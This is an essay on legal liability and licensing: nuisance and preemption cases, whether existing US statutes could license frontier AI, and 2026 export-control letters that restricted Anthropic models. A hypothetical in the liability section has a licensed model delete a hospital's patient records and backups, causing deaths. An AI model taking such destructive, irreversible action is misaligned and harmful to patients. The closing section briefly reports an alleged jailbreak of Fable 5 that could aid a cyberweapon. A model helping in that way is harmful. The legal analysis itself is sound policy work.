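Companies have a better argument for protection when the permit is long and technical and deals with the harm at issue. Biffa, a waste company, ran a landfill in Hertfordshire under a 2003 permit with conditions on how to control odors. The site was one of the first in the country to take waste that had already been through a sorting station, and this waste was older and more organic as a result. Complaints began within a week of opening and recurred for five years. In 2007 Biffa was found guilty on four charges of breaching the odor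 condition, and 152 households later sued for nuisance.

The households chose not to rely on any breach of the permit. Biffa argued that a company that had satisfied a mass of environmental rules should not then be liable as if the rules did not exist. The trial judge agreed. He held that the common law had to "march in step with" modern regulation, so that using land in compliance with the permit was reasonable and therefore not a nuisance.

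The Court of Appeal reversed this in *Barr & Ors v Biffa Waste Services Limited* (Carnwath, 2012). Carnwath reasoned that nuisance law had coexisted with statutory controls since the 19th century, and that a regulatory scheme did not reduce private rights unless the legislation authorized the nuisance expressly or by implication. The households did not need to prove negligence or a breach of the permit. If compliance mattered at all, Biffa would have to prove it.

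Carnwath also noted that the smell seemed to have surprised both Biffa and the regulator. This is a good practical reason for the rule, because when a permit covers a new process, the agency may never have considered the harm that actually occurs. Treating its approval as a defense would make the neighbors bear the harm it missed. But the rule is expensive to enforce. The damages were unlikely to exceed a few tens of thousands of pounds, while each side had spent about £3 million on the case.

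Parliament can give an official's approval the same force as its own. Under section 158 of the Planning Act 2008, developers of major infrastructure projects get the defense of statutory authority when a minister approves the project by order. *Planning for nuisance?* (2011) examines this change. Neighbors who lose their claims get compensation under section 152 instead. In *Coventry*, the UK Supreme Court treated these provisions as further evidence that ordinary planning permission does not provide this defense.

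### Licensed plutonium and approved catheters

US law reaches much the same result through a different doctrine, preemption. Most injury claims arise under state law, and a company with a federal license argues that federal law overrides them.

Karen Silkwood was a laboratory analyst at a federally licensed plant in Oklahoma that made plutonium fuel. Over three days in November 1974, monitors found plutonium on her body and then in her apartment. She died in an unrelated car accident the following week, and her father sued the plant's operator, Kerr-McGee. Federal investigators had found only one violation, a missing record of the dates of two urine samples, although other evidence suggested wider failures to follow the rules. The jury awarded $505,000 for the harm and $10 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

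In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that federal law did not bar a $10 million punitive award against the company. Kerr-McGee had a strong argument, because the Court had held a year earlier, in the California nuclear case, that states may not regulate nuclear safety, and a $10 million penalty for unsafe conduct looks a lot like regulation. But Congress had provided no federal remedy for people injured by radiation, and the majority found it hard to believe that Congress would remove every state remedy without comment. When Congress set up an insurance scheme for nuclear accidents in 1957, it had assumed that victims would sue under state law. The company therefore had to show that Congress meant to exclude punitive damages, but it failed to do so.

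The majority admitted the tension between exclusive federal safety regulation and state damages but said Congress had chosen to tolerate it. Justice Blackmun dissented, arguing that this made little sense because Congress had kept states out for their lack of technical expertise, yet a jury could now punish a plant for not taking whatever precautions the jury thought adequate. The Court sent the case back for a decision on whether the evidence supported the award and whether it was too large. The parties settled in 1986 for $1.38 million.

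Congress wrote a different rule for medical devices. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 forbid states to impose safety or effectiveness requirements on devices that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal requirements. In 1996 a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery during surgery. He and his wife sued the manufacturer, claiming among other things that the design was defective. In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), eight justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the federal law blocked their claims, because a jury verdict that the catheter should have been safer would have added a state requirement to the FDA's.

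The protection depended on the kind of approval as well as the wording of the clause. The catheter had gone through premarket approval, in which the FDA spends an average of 1,200 hours reviewing each application. The manufacturer may then make almost no changes to the device without the agency's permission. Most new high-risk devices reached the market because the FDA found them substantially equivalent to an older product. In 2005 it authorized 3,148 devices that way and gave premarket approval to 32. The Court had held in 1996 that this quicker route did not block suits, because it tested devices for equivalence rather than safety.

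The same agency approves prescription drugs after a similarly demanding review, but the law on those drugs has no clause like the one for devices. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court allowed a musician who lost an arm after an injection to sue the drug's maker over its FDA-approved warning label.

The latest case, *Monsanto v. Durnell*, concerns the weedkiller Roundup. The federal pesticide law bars states from imposing labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held 7–2 that the law blocks suits over a missing cancer warning, according to National Law Review's *SCOTUS*. The EPA had reviewed Roundup's active ingredient repeatedly since 1974, concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer, and never required the warning. Hjelmaas's *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*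 reports that Justices Sotomayor and Kagan joined the majority, so the vote crossed ideological lines.

Lawyers disagree about how far the decision reaches. The law firm Dechert expects it to affect over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and some foods, which are covered by similar clauses. *Supreme Court Reinforces EPA's Primary Role in Pesticide Labeling* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes the holding more narrowly, as covering health warnings that the EPA had assessed and found unnecessary. The narrower reading seems safer because the EPA had examined the risk. The clause is also about labels, so it offers less protection against a claim that the product itself is badly designed.

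In both countries, a license protects a company from liability only as far as the legislature provides. Without such a provision, compliance with a license is usually just evidence in the company's favor. Under the ordinary US rule, a company that follows a regulation can still be negligent if a reasonable company would have taken further precautions. A state legislature can change this rule for claims under its own law. Michigan, for example, passed a law in the 1990s that shielded the makers of FDA-approved drugs from most suits, and repealed it in 2023.

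### Asking a court to cancel the approval

The second kind of lawsuit challenges the approval itself. In these suits, a license and a statute differ more in the protection they give, because judges ask different questions about each.

| Ground | Challenge to a federal license | Challenge to an act of Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Did a statute let the agency do this? | Does the Constitution let Congress do this? |
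| Procedure | Did the agency follow the steps the law requires? | Did both houses pass the bill and present it to the president? |
| Reasons | Do the reasons the agency gave at the time make sense? | Could any rational reason support the law? |
| Evidence | Does the agency's record support its findings? | Congress needs no record for ordinary economic laws |

An agency can lose in court even when its decision might have been right. In 1983 the Supreme Court overturned an agency's decision to drop a rule requiring automatic seat belts or airbags, because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. The agency's lawyers were not allowed to supply a better explanation in court, so the agency had to reconsider and give its own reasons.

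Congress doesn't have to explain why it passed a law. In a 1993 case about cable television, the Supreme Court said that an economic law may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence". Judges are stricter when a law restricts a fundamental right such as free speech, but a law that permits a risky activity seldom restricts such a right directly.

A statute can limit how much accident victims recover. The 1957 nuclear insurance scheme capped total liability for an accident at $560 million, which might have left victims of a major accident with a small fraction of their losses. People living near planned reactors in North Carolina challenged the cap, and in 1978 the Supreme Court upheld it as a rational way to encourage private nuclear power. The Court noted that the scheme gave victims something in return, including an assured fund and a promise that Congress would consider further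 help. It did not decide whether the Constitution requires such a substitute, so a complete shield with no compensation is less certain to be valid.

It also matters who may bring a challenge, as the dispute over the Texas nuclear waste license showed. Time limits differ between seeking judicial review of a permission and suing the business that holds it. The Wheelers were too late to seek judicial review of the planning permission, but they could still sue the farm.

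### The pipeline that Congress approved

The Mountain Valley Pipeline carries natural gas about 300 miles from West Virginia to Virginia. Federal energy regulators approved it in 2017, but it also needed permits from several other agencies. Environmental groups challenged those permits in the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. The court repeatedly threw out permits because an agency had not properly considered factors like erosion or endangered species. The agencies issued new ones, and the groups sued again.

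In June 2023 Congress ended this in section 324 of the Fiscal Responsibility Act, a law mainly about the federal debt limit. Congress ratified the permits the pipeline already had and ordered the Army to issue any it still needed within 21 days. It also removed the courts' power to review the permits, even in pending cases. Only the D.C. Circuit could hear a claim that section 324 itself was invalid or that an agency had exceeded the authority it granted.

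The Fourth Circuit halted construction that July anyway, while it considered the groups' argument that Congress had violated the separation of powers by in effect telling judges who should win a pending case. The Supreme Court lifted the halt later that month without giving reasons. In August the Fourth Circuit dismissed the cases, and gas began to flow in June 2024.

An 1872 case about Civil War property gives the groups' argument some support, but modern cases favor Congress. In 1992 the Supreme Court let Congress change the law governing logging in certain forests while suits about them were pending, even though the new law mentioned those suits by name. In 2018 it let Congress end litigation over one piece of land in Michigan, though no majority agreed on why. Congress can probably rescue a single project as long as it changes the law rather than ordering a court to reach a result under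 the old law.

Section 324 made the permits' reasoning irrelevant in court without improving it. Its protection is limited, because it covers review of what the agencies did and does not mention damages claims against the company. For example, a landowner who sued for damages because the builders flooded a field would not be asking the court to review a permit.

### When ratification is not enough

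The parliament of Wallonia, the French-speaking region of Belgium, tried something similar in 2008, after residents near Liège airport and elsewhere had challenged building permits for airport and railway works. It passed a decree that ratified the permits, citing overriding reasons of public interest. Belgium's highest administrative court could review permits but not legislation, so the decree could have ended the residents' cases.

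EU law requires an environmental assessment and public participation for large projects. It used to exempt projects whose details a legislature adopted by a specific act, on the theory that the legislative process would inform the public just as well. In *Boxus* (2011), the EU Court of Justice held that the exemption applied only if the act settled the project in enough detail to serve as a real development consent and the legislature had enough information about the environmental effects. A decree that merely ratified an existing permit, without a substantive legislative process of its own, did not qualify.

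The Court added that a judge must be able to check whether a legislature has met these conditions. If national law provides no such review, any national court hearing a case must carry out the review itself and, if necessary, disregard the legislation.

Section 324 would probably have had difficulty passing this test, since Congress attached it to an urgent bill on another subject. But no higher legislature can override Congress, whereas EU law overrides a Belgian decree. The EU Court did not rule out parliamentary approval of projects, and its ruling depended on the wording of an environmental directive, which the EU has since narrowed further. The ruling might matter for a data center, but it would not directly govern a law approving an AI model.

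Still, *Boxus* raises the sensible question of whether legislators considered the competing interests before replacing a license with a statute. Courts defer to legislatures partly because they assume members did so, and in Wallonia there was little sign that they had.

### A licensed model that causes serious damage

Suppose Congress requires a license to release a frontier model. The agency tests one model for its ability to hack and to help with biological weapons, then approves it, and the developer meets every license condition. Months later, a hospital chain uses the model to manage its computer systems. While freeing up storage, the model deletes patient records and their backups. Patients miss treatment and several die. Their families and the hospital sue the developer for negligence under state law.

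If the licensing statute does not address liability, the developer could plead that the government authorized the release, but after *Silkwood* that would be unlikely to defeat the claim. The English defense would not help either, because deleting a hospital's records is not the inevitable result of releasing a model, even one that Parliament had approved by name. Statutory authority is most useful against claims over constant side effects, such as the hum of a data center, and does little for accidents.

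A better defense is that federal law made it impossible for the developer to do what the families say it should have done. In 2011 the Supreme Court used this reasoning to protect makers of generic drugs, who had to use the same warning label as the brand-name product. Levine's claim survived partly because the drug's maker could have strengthened its warning without asking first. The defense would therefore depend largely on whether the license let the developer add a safeguard on its own or required it to wait for the agency's permission.

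The developer could also offer its compliance as evidence of reasonable care. This would be persuasive if the agency had tested how the model handles destructive commands. Here the agency tested for hacking and biological weapons, so its approval is weak evidence that the developer took reasonable care to keep the model from deleting backups. The developer would still have ordinary defenses, such as that the hospital gave the model far too much access. But it would have to argue them before a jury and could face punitive damages.

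Suppose Congress had copied the medical device clause. The developer would argue that any jury verdict requiring a safer model would add to the federal requirements. The developer would have to show that the agency had reviewed this model's safety and imposed specific requirements on it. A license that only confirmed that the new model resembled an older one might not be enough.

The families would look for changes since the approval. *Riegel* protected a device sold in the form the FDA had approved, and AI companies often change their models and the surrounding software. If the developer had changed how the model handles files without telling the agency, it could lose that protection. The families might also argue that the developer broke a federal requirement and that state law merely provides damages for the breach. The U.S. Supreme Court allowed such "parallel" claims in 1996 and did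 not decide in *Riegel* whether the Riegels had one.

Congress could go further and bar all damages suits over licensed models. The developer would then probably win early, and the families could argue only that the bar is unconstitutional, which the 1978 nuclear decision makes difficult. A cap on damages with an insurance fund would be easier to defend and would give the families some compensation.

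The families might also ask a court to cancel the license, arguing that the agency ignored evidence of the danger. Winning could take the model off the market but would not compensate them. If Congress had ratified the license, as it did the Mountain Valley pipeline's permits, they would lose that suit but could continue their suit for damages.

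## Could the United States license frontier AI under laws it already has?

Congress has not passed a licensing law for frontier models, so a president who wanted to require licenses would have to rely on a statute written for something else. The closest precedent is genetic engineering, which the US government has overseen for fifty years without a general law on the subject.

### Genetic engineering without a new statute

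In the early 1970s scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some worried that bacteria carrying this "recombinant" DNA might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued safety guidelines that banned a few kinds of experiment and required tighter containment for riskier work. An expert committee reviewed the hardest cases.

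NIH had no power to license laboratories, so it made compliance with its guidelines a condition of its grants. This was a real threat to universities. Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, lost federal grants after he tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without the required approval. But a company that took no NIH money could legally ignore the guidelines. Many companies followed them anyway, and Eli Lilly sought NIH's approval before it used modified bacteria to make insulin on a large scale.

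A federal committee looked for an existing statute that would bind everybody. One candidate was section 361 of the Public Health Service Act, which allows regulations to prevent the spread of communicable disease. In 1977 the committee concluded that no existing law clearly covered all the research, and it recommended a new one. Its caution about section 361 looks sensible now, because that section failed to support the nationwide halt on evictions in 2021.

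Congress considered several bills, including one from Senator Edward Kennedy that would have created an independent commission to regulate the work. None passed. Scientists lobbied against them, and new evidence suggested that the early fears were exaggerated. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, passed an ordinance in 1977 that applied the NIH guidelines to everyone in the city, including companies.

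The lack of a statute mattered more once scientists wanted to take modified organisms outdoors. In 1983 NIH approved a University of California plan to spray potato plants with bacteria altered to reduce frost damage. The Foundation on Economic Trends, an activist group, sued under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the D.C. Circuit held that NIH had not adequately considered whether the bacteria might spread, and it kept the experiment on hold. The lawsuit worked only because the university needed NIH's approval, and a company that didn't need it could have gone ahead without an environmental study.

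In June 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology. It divided products among agencies under statutes they already administered and created no new powers. The FDA took foods and drugs, the Department of Agriculture took plants that might be pests, and the EPA took pesticides and some other microbes. The frost bacteria counted as a pesticide, so a company called Advanced Genetic Sciences needed an EPA permit to test them outdoors. The EPA fined the company for injecting the bacteria into trees on its roof without a permit, a penalty NIH could not have imposed.

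But the old statutes fitted some products badly. The Department of Agriculture could regulate a modified plant only if the plant had some connection to a plant pest. In 2011 the department concluded that it had no authority over a new herbicide-resistant grass, because the developer had used no material from a pest.

The framework succeeded mainly because many of the products were drugs or pesticides, which Congress had already banned from sale without approval. The same approach would give the FDA authority over an AI model sold as a medical device, but no equivalent ban covers general-purpose models.

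### The Defense Production Act

The most thorough search for an AI equivalent comes from the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) asks whether the government could use current statutes to license AI hardware and the creation and release of frontier models. It concludes that the government could not, at least not through a comprehensive system. It then ranks more than a dozen laws by how much each might contribute. The rankings estimate how likely the government is to use each law and are not intended to predict who would win in court.

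Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, to let the president direct private industry for national defense. It has since expanded the definition of "national defense" to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Three of the Act's titles are still in force. Title I covers compulsion, Title III covers subsidies, and Title VII covers information and voluntary agreements.

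President Biden used Title VII of the Defense Production Act in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Section 705 of the Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The order told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, powerful general-purpose models. Until the department set its own threshold, this meant models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (basic arithmetic steps), or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies had to describe their training runs and how they protected the model weights, and report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful.

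The order didn't let the government stop a company from training a dangerous model. The company had to report its plans and disclose its test results, but it didn't have to pass any test. Even so, critics argued that the Act was about production rather than restriction. Bullock and colleagues thought this argument weak but conceded that the order was unusual, because the government had mostly used section 705 for one-time surveys of an industry, while the order required reports indefinitely. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, so the courts never settled the matter.

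Section 708, also in Title VII, lets companies make voluntary agreements with the president's approval and gives them a defense against antitrust suits. Rival developers could agree to follow shared safety standards, or to pause if one of them found a dangerous capability. Bullock and colleagues call this a possible "voluntary pseudo-licensing regime", but a developer could legally refuse to join.

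Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the government spend money to increase production. In October 2026, for example, Trump announced that he would use the Act to spend $150 million to boost gasoline and diesel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*. The government could attach safety conditions to similar spending on AI, but like the NIH guidelines, they would bind only those who accept the money. The largest AI developers could decline it, since they can raise far more than $150 million from investors.

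This leaves Title I, which lets the president make a company put government orders ahead of its other work and "allocate materials, services, and facilities". In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its Claude model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, infers that Hegseth meant Title I. He thinks the government might win if it demanded the existing model on new contract terms, but that demanding that Anthropic retrain the model looks more like ordering a new product. The Act does not clearly require a company to make something it doesn't normally sell.

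Hegseth wanted to make a developer supply more than it was willing to, whereas a licensing agency would want to restrain developers. The allocation power is the only part of the Act that could plausibly be used to restrain them.

### Emergency powers and foreign transactions

IEEPA, the emergency powers law in the 2026 tariff case, looks more promising at first because it mentions licenses. In a declared emergency, the president may investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. Bullock and colleagues suggest that the government could use this power to require an American company to pass a safety evaluation before selling access to its model abroad, or a foreign company to pass one before selling access in the United States.

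Executive Order 14110 used IEEPA more narrowly. Under the order, the Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 that would have required American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report transactions that might let a foreigner train a powerful model. The rule was meant to stop foreigners from renting the computing power that export controls prevented them from buying.

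The Act has a large exception. The president may not use it to regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials", such as books, films and news feeds. In 2020 the Trump administration tried to use IEEPA to shut down TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, but two federal judges blocked the attempt, partly because of this exception. Congress passed a separate statute against the app in 2024.

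Nobody knows whether the exception covers AI models. The government could argue that weights are numbers that no human can read, so they are more like a machine part than a book. A developer could answer that customers pay for a chatbot to get text, and that the exception covers information in any format. The developer's argument seems stronger for a chatbot subscription than for a file of weights.

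Even without the exception, IEEPA wouldn't support a license to train. A US company that trains a model in Texas with its own money and computers may have no foreign transaction for the president to prohibit. The government's best reply is that most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, so it could block chip imports except to developers that accept safety conditions. But the president may use IEEPA only against a threat that comes at least substantially from abroad, and a domestic company's careless training run would be hard to describe that way.

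Export control law has a similar boundary. It requires licenses for sending certain goods, software and technology abroad, and the government applied it to model releases in June 2026. Earlier, on January 15, 2025, in the last week of Biden's presidency, the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, published the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required licenses to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced closed models (those whose developers had not published the weights). The threshold for models was again 10<sup>26</sup> operations. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025), these would have been the first export controls on model weights. The controls did not restrict training a model in the United States or selling access to it there.

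On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that officials were told not to enforce the rule and that a formal notice would follow. The announcement alone did not repeal the rule. After a ruling by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, the law firm Pillsbury wrote in 2026 that the rule was still in effect and warned companies that the government has five years to pursue violations.

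Biden's reporting requirement lasted less than fifteen months, and his controls on model weights never operated. A licensing system that a president builds from old statutes is easy for the next president to abandon, and developers know this when they decide how much to invest in complying.

### Less likely candidates

The survey also covers laws that nobody would choose for the purpose if a better one existed.

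| Law | How it might apply to AI | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement Act | federal contracts could require a safety review before a model's release | a company can give up federal contracts |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | the agency could sue over a careless release as an "unfair" practice and seek audits in a settlement | it proceeds case by case, and weapons risks are outside its usual work |
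| Atomic Energy Act | a model that can work out nuclear weapons secrets might need a permit | it covers only one danger, which is hard to prove in advance |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | in an emergency the president could close "devices" that emit radio waves, arguably including computers | no president has ever used it, and part of it concerns navigation aids |
| Federal Select Agent Program | health officials could restrict models that help people obtain listed pathogens | a court would probably find that it exceeds the statute |

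Contract conditions are the closest equivalent to the NIH guidelines, and the government is an important customer for AI companies. To reach companies that don't sell to the government, Bullock and colleagues suggest barring contractors from dealing with developers that ignore the conditions. They think this would probably survive in court, which seems optimistic. When Biden used the Procurement Act to require contractors' employees to be vaccinated, three federal appeals courts ruled against him.

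### A permit rule for training runs

Suppose the Commerce Department issued a rule under the Defense Production Act that required a permit for any training run in the United States of more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations. To get one, a developer would have to show that it could keep the weights secure and test the model for dangerous abilities. If a developer sued, the department would rely on the act's allocation power, arguing that a data center is a facility and cloud computing is a service.

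The Act must first be in force. It has always had an expiry date, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), only a few provisions are exempt, including the one on voluntary agreements. The rest expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress did not extend them until November. The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) reports that Trump signed a stopgap law in early September 2026 that extended defense production authorities again. The text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moves the expiry date to December 11, 2026. The permit rule will lose its legal authority unless Congress keeps renewing the Act.

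If the Defense Production Act is in force, the court has to decide what "allocate" means. Section 101, titled *Priority in contracts and orders*, lets the president allocate facilities "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he considers necessary or appropriate for national defense. The government would argue that a permit is a condition, and that preventing AI-assisted attacks on power grids is national defense.

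It could also show that officials have used this power to require permits before. In October 1950, weeks after the Act passed, the government banned new bowling alleys, dance halls and other places of amusement to save building materials, and a few months later it required permission for most commercial construction. In April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the same section to stop companies from exporting masks and medical gloves without its approval, so the survey is slightly wrong to report that nobody had used the allocation power since the Cold War. The 1950 orders are probably the government's best evidence because they came so soon after the law passed.

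The developer would reply that both cases involved a shortage. Allocating steel means deciding who gets it when the army and the bowling alleys both want it, but the permit rule doesn't determine who gets computing power. A developer that failed the safety test could use the same chips for anything else, including several smaller training runs, and the military would gain nothing.

In 1953 Congress generally ended the use of this power to control civilian markets. Under subsection (b), the president may control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only if he finds that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that defense needs can't otherwise be met without significantly disrupting the normal market and causing appreciable hardship. Trump made these findings for medical supplies in March 2020, when hospitals were running out of masks.

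The government could answer that subsection (b) mentions only "material", whereas the main power covers materials, services and facilities. Congress added services to the main power in 1991 and left subsection (b) alone. On that reading, a rule about using data centers would need no findings. But the Act defines materials to include products and services ancillary to the use of materials, which arguably covers computing on a chip. If the findings are necessary, a president might well be able to find that advanced chips are scarce. That finding would justify reserving chips for the Pentagon, but it has no obvious connection to safety tests.

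The developer's argument is stronger. The government's interpretation fits the individual words, but the developer's explains why Congress put those words in a section about priorities and shortages and why it narrowed them in 1953.

If the court finds the text evenly balanced, the developer would invoke the major questions doctrine. The government could fairly respond that section 101 is the central power of a famous statute, not an obscure provision. Rozenshtein agrees that Congress clearly authorized some compulsion. The government would add that presidents need flexibility on defense. But after *Nebraska* and the tariff case, a court is unlikely to exempt a rule about a domestic industry from the doctrine on that ground.

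The developer would also point out that in 76 years no president has used the Act to decide whether a civilian product is safe enough to make. The Commerce Department would be claiming control over the development of one of the country's largest industries. Trump's executive order of June 2026 disclaimed any mandatory licensing, and members of Congress are still proposing bills to require licenses. Bills that haven't passed are weak evidence of what an old statute means, but judges would notice them. The government would probably lose on this ground even if it had won on the first.

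If no existing statute authorized licensing, the United States could not rely on the president's constitutional powers instead. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him because no statute allowed the seizure.

The government's position is stronger on nondelegation. Promoting the national defense is about as definite a purpose as the "public interest" in the broadcasting law, and in 1948 the Court upheld a wartime law that let officials recover "excessive profits" from contractors. The developer's best use of the doctrine is to argue for a narrow reading of "allocate." If section 101 lets officials decide the terms on which anyone may use any building or machine, it has almost no limits, and a judge might read the word narrowly to avoid that constitutional problem.

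Finally, the department would have to justify the details. The developer would ask why a run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations is dangerous and a more efficient run of half the size is not. An agency may draw an imperfect line if it explains its choice, so a careful department could probably win on this issue, but it would also have to win on all the others.

A narrower rule would have a better chance. Section 705 could probably support a new reporting requirement like Biden's, especially for a limited period. In a real shortage, the president could direct chips to military projects, which would slow other developers as a side effect. Neither measure would let an agency decide that a model is too dangerous to train.

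A rule that would lose in court can still affect what companies do in the meantime. The Act carries criminal penalties, so Rozenshtein expects a company that receives an order under it to comply under protest and immediately ask a judge to suspend the order. He also quotes James Baker, a former military appeals judge, who says that a power the government might have can give it enough leverage to get its way through consultation.

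Congress may soon make Title I harder to use. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would renew the Defense Production Act until 2031 but limit the priorities power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April. A president could meet the new condition by declaring an emergency over AI, but the bill would add no power to license AI.

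## What happened when the US government controlled model releases without a new statute?

In June 2026 the government held back three of the most capable AI models in the world, two with a letter under export control law and the third by request. It never issued anything as ambitious as a permit rule for training runs.

### From a voluntary framework to a shutdown

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), came first, on June 2. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government early access, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model next. Trump cited no particular statute, only his general authority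 under the Constitution and the laws, and he hardly needed more because companies could decline to join the framework.

Ten days later, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a license to let any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its two newest and most powerful models. This applied to people abroad, foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The shutdown also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute while it was testing the two models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues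 US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

The two sides disagree about what prompted the letter. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a company trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a way around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. He said the jailbreak could help make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. According to the company, this had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and that other public models could also find.

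On June 26 Lutnick eased the restriction. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, quotes a second letter in which Lutnick decided that safeguards were good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. The partners were US organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Anthropic no longer needed a license to give access to the organizations on an attached list, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that Fable 5 remained unavailable.

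On the same day, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but limited access to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had planned an open launch and called the change, which the government had requested, "bad news". OpenAI described the limited preview as a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later models. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts both the limited preview and the approval.

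By then the restrictions on Anthropic had ended too. Sawicki (2026), in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, wrote on July 7 that news of the government rescinding its directive had broken days earlier. In mid-July, S&P Global (2026) described the change as only a partial reversal. Sawicki's account is probably more accurate, because lawyers for a company that had sued over the directive also said international access had been restored.

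Executive Order 14409 had given officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. They reportedly finished it in early August but did not publish it. It was still secret in October, and Conner listed things outsiders did not know, including which models it covers, who has been able to read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

The accord that Trump and several AI companies signed in September was voluntary too. A company that broke its later promise to hire external auditors would risk angering the administration but would face no penalty under a licensing law.

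### Did the letter contradict the executive order?

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the June 12 letter a "stark contradiction" of Executive Order 14409, in which Trump had disclaimed mandatory licensing less than two weeks before. That is a fair political criticism, but the letter did not legally conflict with the order. The disclaimer covers only the section on the voluntary framework, and it does not forbid the government from requiring a license under another law. Other sections preserve agencies' existing authority and state that the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

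So Anthropic could not have used the disclaimer as a defense. A president can also revoke an executive order at any time, so a promise in an order is a poor substitute for a limit in a statute.

### What Commerce relied on

US export controls on items with both civilian and military uses rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the Bureau of Industry and Security carries out through the Export Administration Regulations. Unlike the Defense Production Act, the 2018 law plainly lets an agency require licenses, but Anthropic's lawyers could dispute whether letting someone use a chatbot is an export. Duke Power won a similar argument about its purchase in 1968.

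With an "is informed" letter, the bureau can require one company to get a license, effective immediately, without first writing a general rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers that might be involved in weapons programs. The letters are private, and a public rule often follows. No previously known letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

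Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. Lutnick had cited two provisions.

One is section 4817 of title 50, on emerging technologies essential to national security. It lets the department impose interim controls, and it gives as an example informing a person that an export needs a license. This helps the government a good deal, but the section covers technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with public notice and comment. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether the department had gone through that process for Anthropic's models and, if not, why it thought it could skip the process. They also asked who would decide when to restore access, and by what criteria (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

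Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, gave a partial answer at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global, he testified that the letter had no interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export license applications, but Kessler said that "is informed" letters do not necessarily go through the same process. He may well be right, but the four members had asked about identifying a technology, and the rules for reviewing applications do not settle that.

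Lutnick's other provision, a regulation on military intelligence, lets the bureau require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown thinks the two models' reported hacking abilities gave the bureau a factual basis for this concern. But the firm finds no precedent for applying the regulation to every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

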